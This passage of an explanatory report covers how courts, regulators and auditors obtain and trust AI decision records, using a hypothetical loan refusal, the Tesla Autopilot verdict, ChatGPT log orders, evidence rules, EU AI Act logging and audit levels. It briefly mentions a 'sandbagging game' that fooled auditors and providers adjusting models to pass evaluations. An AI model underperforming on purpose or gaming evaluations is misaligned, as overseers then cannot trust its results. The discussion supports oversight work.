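The confirmation message mattered because it contradicted Tesla's belief that the car had sent nothing. PeerReview, the system in which companies exchange signed receipts, would produce such evidence routinely. In this case the message survived by luck, on a computer that the police had kept for five years. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not recover the same data after a crash today.

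### Negligence or concealment

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule against the company without a trial, or at least to treat it as settled that Autopilot was defective. Bloom refused in April 2025. She found that Tesla had been negligent in failing to locate the data, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs also had everything they had requested by three months before the trial. Bloom ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and analysing the data.

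According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The testimony is compatible with Bloom's finding, because an employee could delete a file or its index entry without intending to hide evidence. Neither the testimony nor Bloom's order establishes why Tesla's search failed.

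Some later reports make the finding sound harsher than it was. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes an October 2025 sanction against Tesla for "willful" violations to the trial judge, but a different judge, Michael Robinson, imposed it in a different death case, as Electrek had reported earlier.

### What the snapshot showed

The jury saw a video that the hacker had made from the snapshot, showing what the car had detected. The car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, but it planned a path through where the couple stood. At 62 miles per hour, it would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs also argued that the radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact at that speed.

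Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the data was "amazingly helpful" to the company because it proved that an attentive driver would have had time to react. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) added that the car had given McGee one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. One of these warned that cruise control would not brake because McGee's foot was on the accelerator. The plaintiffs' lawyer used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending.

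The snapshot was good evidence of what the system detected and planned, but it could not establish whether a car that behaves this way is defective. To argue that it was, the plaintiffs relied mainly on Tesla's design choices. They said Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* explains.

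In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at about $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had already settled with the victims. The Marquette article points out that the result would not carry over to most Autopilot lawsuits, in which the person killed was the driver. In most states, a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing.

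### What the missing data did to Tesla's credibility

Tesla complains in its motion that three witnesses testified only about how it handled the data. According to the motion, Bloom ruled after the jury heard them that the subject was irrelevant to punitive damages, but still let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla also quotes the plaintiffs' main liability expert, who told the press that the jury awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up.

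Tesla has an interest in blaming the verdict on evidence that it thinks the judge should have excluded. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports on a webinar in which two outside specialists discussed the missing data but attributed the size of the award to Tesla's marketing and to the fact that the victims were bystanders. The specialists had not yet been able to read the trial transcripts. The jury did not have to explain its award, so no one can say how much of the $200 million was a response to the missing data. But if Tesla had produced the snapshot in 2023, the jury would have seen the same video without hearing three witnesses testify about how the company had handled it.

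Tesla maintains that McGee alone caused the crash and that its failure to find the data was an honest mistake. It had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Condon (2025), *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

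The attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026. If the court does not overturn the verdict, they want it to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. Business groups also filed a brief for Tesla, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

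### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In the copyright cases against OpenAI, the records were easy to find, and the parties disputed how many the company should keep and hand over. The New York Times and other publishers claim that OpenAI copied their work to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces it. They wanted to see ChatGPT's responses to users to find out how often this happens.

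In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise customers or API customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to people outside the lawsuit. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, and the duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September.

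The two sides then argued over how much OpenAI had to produce. The publishers had first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million. In October, OpenAI proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this in November and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, after removing information that identified users. Stein affirmed her decision in January 2026.

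OpenAI argued that more than 99.99% of the 20 million conversations were irrelevant, which would leave at most 2,000 that mattered to the publishers' claims of copying. But the publishers also needed the rest to calculate what share of all conversations reproduced their work. Wang also considered them relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence, which depends partly on what people use ChatGPT for. And if OpenAI had searched the conversations itself, the publishers would have had to rely on its choice of search terms. METR's investigators had a similar problem when OpenAI's first searches for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack found only about 30% of the relevant activity.

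The privacy objection is still serious. People tell ChatGPT about illnesses, marriages and legal trouble, and a detailed story can identify its author even without a name. The judges relied on three protections: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the logs. Stein also reasoned that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the government has tapped. That is true, but few users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to read those conversations.

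A reviewer would face the same conflict on a smaller scale if they wanted other applicants' files to show that the bank treats a whole postcode unfairly.

### Getting a machine record into evidence

Before a US federal court admits a record, the party offering it must authenticate it by showing that the record is what they claim it is. The standard is low, since the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the record authentic. Three of the Federal Rules of Evidence are especially useful for machine records.

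| Rule | What the party provides | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 901(b)(9) | Evidence that describes a process and shows that it produces an accurate result | An engineer testifies about how the bank's software logs each model reply |
| 902(13) | A qualified person's written certificate to the same effect | The engineer signs a certificate and need not appear in court |
| 902(14) | A certificate that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually because their hashes match | A technician certifies a copy of the March log |

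The two certificate rules, in effect since 2017, are meant to spare parties the cost of calling a witness whom nobody intends to challenge. The other side must receive notice and can still object. Rule 902(14) suits evidence such as a forensic copy of a car's computer. If the technician hashes the original memory and the copy, and the hashes match, nobody has to testify that the copying worked.

According to the official notes to Rule 902(13), a certificate establishes only authenticity. A court can accept that a certified spreadsheet came from the computer, but the opponent can still argue that its figures are unreliable. A certified loan log, like a signed one, could still contain the wrong income.

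The phrase "accurate result" in Rule 901(b)(9) can obscure this difference. A logging program produces an accurate result if it copies the model's reply correctly, while a lending model does so only if its judgement of the applicant is sound. Evidence about the logging program therefore doesn't establish anything about the lending model's judgement. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* studies court opinions that apply the rule, in response to a law professor's call to abolish it.

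### The proposed rule for AI output

Rule 702 requires a party calling a human expert to show that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. An AI system's output can amount to the same kind of opinion. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that such output might now reach a jury without passing this test, either through a certificate under Rule 902(13) or through a witness who merely "pressed the button". The opponent cannot cross-examine the software to expose its errors.

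The committee that Furman chairs therefore drafted Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output offered without an expert. The committee received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), and held two hearings. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

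They also disagreed about whether a court should always require an expert to explain AI output or whether unbiased validation tests could be enough. In May 2026, the committee revised the draft to require an expert ordinarily and allow other proof in exceptional circumstances. The new version also requires reasonable notice to the other side and refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machine-generated evidence.

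The committee did not recommend adopting even this version. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the body above the committee sent the rule back for revision and further study, along with the separate problem of faked recordings. The committee scheduled a conference with technical experts and practitioners for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated in May 2026 that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

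Rule 707 would probably apply to only some uses of the bank's log. If the bank offered the model's assessment to prove that the applicant was a bad risk, it would be offering an opinion and would have to show the model was reliable. If the applicant offered the same entry to prove that the model gave "postcode" as its reason, the entry would be evidence of what the model wrote, and authenticating it should be enough.

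### The British Post Office

Courts can do great harm by assuming a computer is right. From 1999, the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon often falsely showed money missing from a branch, and the Post Office treated the people who ran the branches as thieves. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that involved Horizon data. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or businesses.

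Until 1999, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. The Post Office and Fujitsu had most of that evidence, including detailed transaction data and reports of known errors. In many cases, prosecutors neither obtained the detailed data nor disclosed the errors to the defence.

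In 2019, after a group of Post Office branch managers sued, the High Court found that the Horizon accounting system contained faults that could create false shortfalls. It also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the system, could change branch accounts remotely without the manager's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions that relied on Horizon data in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. In January 2025, the government asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

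The legal presumption was reasonable for an ordinary clock or calculator, whose faults are usually obvious. But a manager who saw a shortfall on the screen could not tell a software fault from a theft. The applicant in the loan case would be in much the same position if the court presumed that the bank's log was complete and its software had read the form correctly. Requiring the bank to produce its error reports and its original input would be a small burden by comparison.

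### What a person refused credit must be told

In February 2025, the EU's highest court decided a dispute similar to the loan case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached that result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

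The court ruled that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to produce the result. Providing an algorithm, another complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because none of these would be concise and intelligible to her. The explanation has to let her check whether the data were correct and challenge the decision. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

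That suggestion is much like the counterfactual test described earlier. The bank might tell the applicant that the model refused the application in 27 of 30 runs with the real income of 31,400, but in only 3 of 30 with an income of 36,000. This would help the applicant far more than a file of billions of weights. But the ruling concerns the principles actually applied, so the bank would have to run the test on the input and model version from March.

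The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the bank might argue that it doesn't cover this refusal, because the loan officer confirmed it. In 2023, the same court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to the bank's model if its officers almost always follow the model's recommendation.

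Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The court held that a company making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out disclosure of all trade secrets in advance. An authority or judge in the loan case could therefore examine details of the model that the applicant never receives.

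## What access companies grant and laws require

A court or regulator can order a company to produce a record only while the record exists. Under the main providers' current terms, the provider would normally have deleted its copy of the March loan request long before the applicant complained in September. EU law will eventually require companies to keep some logs for at least six months, and it lets the European Commission examine certain models directly, but neither measure would help this applicant much.

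### How long the provider's copy lasts

Providers keep their customers' requests mainly to detect misuse. OpenAI stores API prompts and replies in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or needed to protect its services or other people from harm. For its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos families, Anthropic keeps everything for at least 30 days and then normally deletes it, according to its *Covered Models*. Its terms for other models are less clear. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic keeps no prompts or replies by default, but in *How long do you store my organization's data?* it promises only to delete them within 30 days.

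Google keeps prompts and outputs from its Gemini API for developers for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. On its cloud platform, Google may keep prompts that its software flags as suspicious for up to 90 days, though customers with a master agreement are exempt by default. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic to OpenAI's closed models, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

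The table applies these terms to a refusal on 10 March.

| Service | What the company keeps by default | Normally gone by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts and replies | 9 April |
| Anthropic API, Fable and Mythos models | Prompts and replies | About 9 April |
| Anthropic API, other models | Nothing, or prompts and replies for up to 30 days | 9 April |
| Google, Gemini API for developers | Prompts and outputs | 4 May |
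| Google Cloud, most of Google's own models | Flagged prompts only | 8 June |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 | Prompts and replies | 9 April |

The exceptions mostly preserve suspected misuse rather than the ordinary decisions an auditor would need to check. If Anthropic's software flags a conversation as breaking the company's rules, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the software's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's servers could therefore still hold a suspected cyberattack from March in September, but they would not hold an ordinary loan refusal from the same month.

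Whether a copy survives can also depend on which OpenAI interface the bank's programmer chose. If the loan software used the Conversations interface, which stores a running exchange, OpenAI would keep the text until someone deleted it. If it used the simpler chat completions interface, OpenAI would by default keep only the 30-day abuse log.

The bank could keep its own copy for as long as the law allows, but someone has to arrange this. Google's cloud platform can write requests and replies to a customer's own database, but this feature is off by default, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for business customers for 30 days and advises anyone who needs them for longer to download them continuously.

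### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Some customers can arrange zero data retention, which means the provider stores no prompts or replies after answering a request. A bank is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists financial records among the sensitive information that customers want to protect. The bank would then have the only copy of the loan request from the first day, and the reviewer could not check for missing entries by comparing the bank's records with the provider's.

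Even when a customer uses OpenAI's models through Google under a zero-retention arrangement, Google records billing and operational data, such as the number of tokens. If these records show two requests at 10:41 and the bank's log has only one, the reviewer can ask about the missing one. But on the Gemini API for developers, Google removes identifying details such as IP addresses before it makes the log entry, so matching its records to the bank's would be harder.

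Customers mostly have to trust that the provider stores nothing. Microsoft lets approved customers check the "ContentLogging" setting, which appears as "false" when storage for abuse monitoring is off. This confirms how Microsoft has configured the account, but an outsider can't verify that no copy exists.

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether zero retention is safe for the most capable models. Anthropic generally doesn't offer it for Fable and Mythos, because a sophisticated attacker can spread an attack over many requests that each look harmless. In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that customers would dislike the policy and that it could hurt the business. OpenAI accepts that some attacks can be seen only by looking across several conversations. One of its executives gave the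 example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one.

OpenAI's solution, Private Safety Processing, automatically checks for such patterns while the text stays on computers the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic is introducing a similar option, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets the customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud storage. In the meantime, it is temporarily offering some customers zero retention for its Fable models.

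These systems are a reasonable way to catch customers who misuse a model without exposing everyone else's data, but they are much less useful to someone in a dispute with the customer. In the loan case, the bank would control all the stored text, and an alert about possible hacking would give the reviewer no information about the refusal.

The provider could improve the evidence without keeping any readable text. It could store a hash of each request and reply, with a random number added, and leave the text and random number with the bank. The reviewer could then check in September that the bank's copy was genuine and that the number of requests matched.

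### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its logging rules will apply to these systems from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. They therefore do not cover a refusal in March 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates.

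Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The Act specifies the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those logs must include:

- when each use began and ended
- which database the system searched
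- the input that led to a match
- who verified the result

Article 12 has no similar list for lending, so the bank has to work out which events are relevant. Such a list could have required the applicant's data and the loan officer's name. The article also does not expressly require the full prompt, the retrieved documents, the random seed or a hash of the weights, so a log could comply and still be useless for replaying the decision.

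Providers and deployers of high-risk systems must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly law on personal data, provides otherwise. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* give the text of the two provisions.

Here, "provider" covers anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name. A bank that built its loan software around a rented model could therefore be both provider and deployer of the high-risk system. The company hosting the model would probably have no duty under these articles to keep its own logs, and could continue deleting them after 30 days.

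The six-month minimum is also short for a loan dispute. If only that minimum applied, the bank could delete the record of a 10 March refusal in the second week of September, perhaps a few days before the complaint arrived. But the Act requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which gives a regulator grounds to ask for longer. Banks must also keep these logs with the documentation that EU financial services law already requires, so the actual period may depend on that law.

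*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that ordinary system logs will not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and errors does not capture. The loan officer's click is an example. It is less certain that Article 12 legally requires more detail, since its wording leaves much room for interpretation.

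### Draft standards and protection against changes

Technical standards should eventually make the logging duties more specific. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on the draft. The European standards organisations plan to publish it in May 2027 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 18229-1*), which would leave companies about six months before the first duties apply.

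*EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the drafts as they stood in December 2025. Under these drafts, systems would log routine activity, automated checks and human interventions. When something went wrong, they would also log the error, any retries and any fallback. In the loan case, the reviewer could see from a retry entry that a first reply had been discarded.

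The AI Act's logging articles (12, 19 and 26) do not require hashes, signatures or any other way to detect later changes, so they would allow a bank to keep its log in a file that its administrators can edit without trace. VDE mentions secure backups and strict rules on who may read, write or delete logs. These protect against outsiders and careless employees, but not against the bank itself, because the bank decides who has permission.

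The same drafts would let a third party see the logs only if it had the necessary permissions and guaranteed to store them securely and delete them when it no longer needed them. An outside reviewer would still need the bank's consent, or a court or regulator with the power to require access.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the one the bank rents. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, its AI Office can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing.

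The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what this access can include. The table gives a possible use for each kind of access, based on the methods described earlier.

| Access | Possible use |
|---|---|
| API | Changing one fact in a prompt and comparing the answers |
| Source code | Looking for filters or settings that change an answer |
| Weights | Retraining the model to bring out hidden abilities |
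| Hosting infrastructure | Checking which model the servers actually run |
| Inspecting and modifying the system's state | Changing internal activity during a run to test what causes a behaviour |

The Commission can ask for everything the provider's own employees can use, and for more if the evaluation needs it. It can also set minimum speeds, so a provider could not meet the request with a connection too slow for thousands of tests. This is more access than the auditors had in any of the experiments described earlier. But even auditors with access to the weights can reach wrong conclusions, as the sandbagging game showed.

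The regulation also lets the Commission require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as this is necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could read the test questions and adjust the model to pass them, or work out what the Commission suspected. But without logging, the provider would have no independent record of the tests. If the two sides later disagreed about what the model did, they would have to rely on the Commission's log. The Commission could reduce this problem by timestamping a hash of its log each day and revealing the contents only after the evaluation, though the regulation doesn't require it to.

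Providers get some procedural protection. They have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings that could lead to a fine, and they receive the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the provider names in advance, can normally see the whole unredacted file but may not pass its contents on to the provider.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. When choosing them, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with an AI provider, and any contracts between them and a provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which is sensible because the few groups with enough experience have often gained it by working with the companies.

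These powers serve the Commission, and through it the public, but they give the loan applicant no right to an evaluation, the weights or the results. A company that builds a general-purpose model into its own system, called a "downstream provider", can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If the complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings, it must hear the complainant before closing them without a decision on a fine. The bank might qualify as a downstream provider but the applicant would not, although the Act separately lets anyone complain to a national authority about an infringement.

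An evaluation under Article 92 would also miss evidence needed for this dispute, because it covers the general-purpose model, while the bank holds the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the loan officer's approval. The Commission might find that the model reacts to postcodes in general without learning whether the bank's instructions caused or prevented this in March. The applicant would do better to rely on the right to an explanation under EU data protection law, which applies to the applicant's own case.

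### How much auditors see now

Auditors without legal powers see only what a company agrees to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information and publicly available products. Companies that give more access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. These companies can strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessors publish. An unfavourable result may be softened or never published.

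They propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the audit can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about particular systems, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Conclusions about risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
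| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | A finding that rules out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The best current audits reach only AAL-1, the lowest level, so the average audit falls below it. Brundage and colleagues want every developer of leading models to reach AAL-1 as a starting point. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from a larger market for audits. But their account of current practice fits what happened at OpenAI, where METR had to accept the company's limits on scope and publication.

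The scale is useful because "audit" can mean anything from a week of queries to months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for technical and organisational reasons. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models have since removed one technical obstacle, but auditors at AAL-4 would still have to rule out hidden models, unreported tests and misleading internal documents.

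Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and software. They want each report to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change. In the loan dispute, an AAL-1 certificate from January would be weak evidence about the model in March if the provider had updated it in February.

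To keep auditors independent, they recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also want rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits, since an auditor who depends on fees from the audited company has a reason to please it.

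### Security, trade secrets and privacy

Companies have real reasons to limit access. For example, anyone who copies the weights has the model, and no one can take it back. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) studied these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The project, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from AI companies.

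Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen or misused login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The study then rates how serious each risk is for six kinds of access, from simple queries to model internals, training data and computing infrastructure. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates of theft or leaks, so they can help a company choose precautions but can't show how often an auditor with access to the weights would cause harm. The study also leaves out regulators and law enforcement, so it does not settle how the Commission should protect what it obtains under Article 92.

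Hurel and colleagues conclude that the present situation is bad for both companies, which restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators, who lack the information they need. They propose matching the precautions to the access granted. Evaluators would see only what their task requires, for a limited time, under controls designed on the assumption that someone will eventually break in. The company, the evaluator or both would be responsible for each control.

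For trade secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. This resembles the Commission's rule on outside lawyers and experts, and financial auditors already work under similar terms. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material the company cannot share directly. This is riskier, because AI tools made errors in METR's investigation. Auditors who cannot see the originals may be unable to catch such mistakes, so someone independent should at least check a random sample.

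Privacy is a stronger objection to keeping text than to granting access to a model. A provider that stored every loan application for years would create a large target for thieves and would hold financial details of people who never chose to deal with it. If the bank kept the text longer and the provider kept only hashes, most of these problems would be avoided, since the bank usually has the applicants' files anyway.

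In the loan case, security and trade secrets are fairly weak grounds for refusing all access, because the reviewer does not need a copy of the weights. The provider could load the March version on an isolated server and let the reviewer run the counterfactual test there. The reviewer would take away only the model's answers, and access would end the same day. The reviewer would still need evidence that the server was running the right model, such as an attestation that matches a hash the provider published before the dispute.
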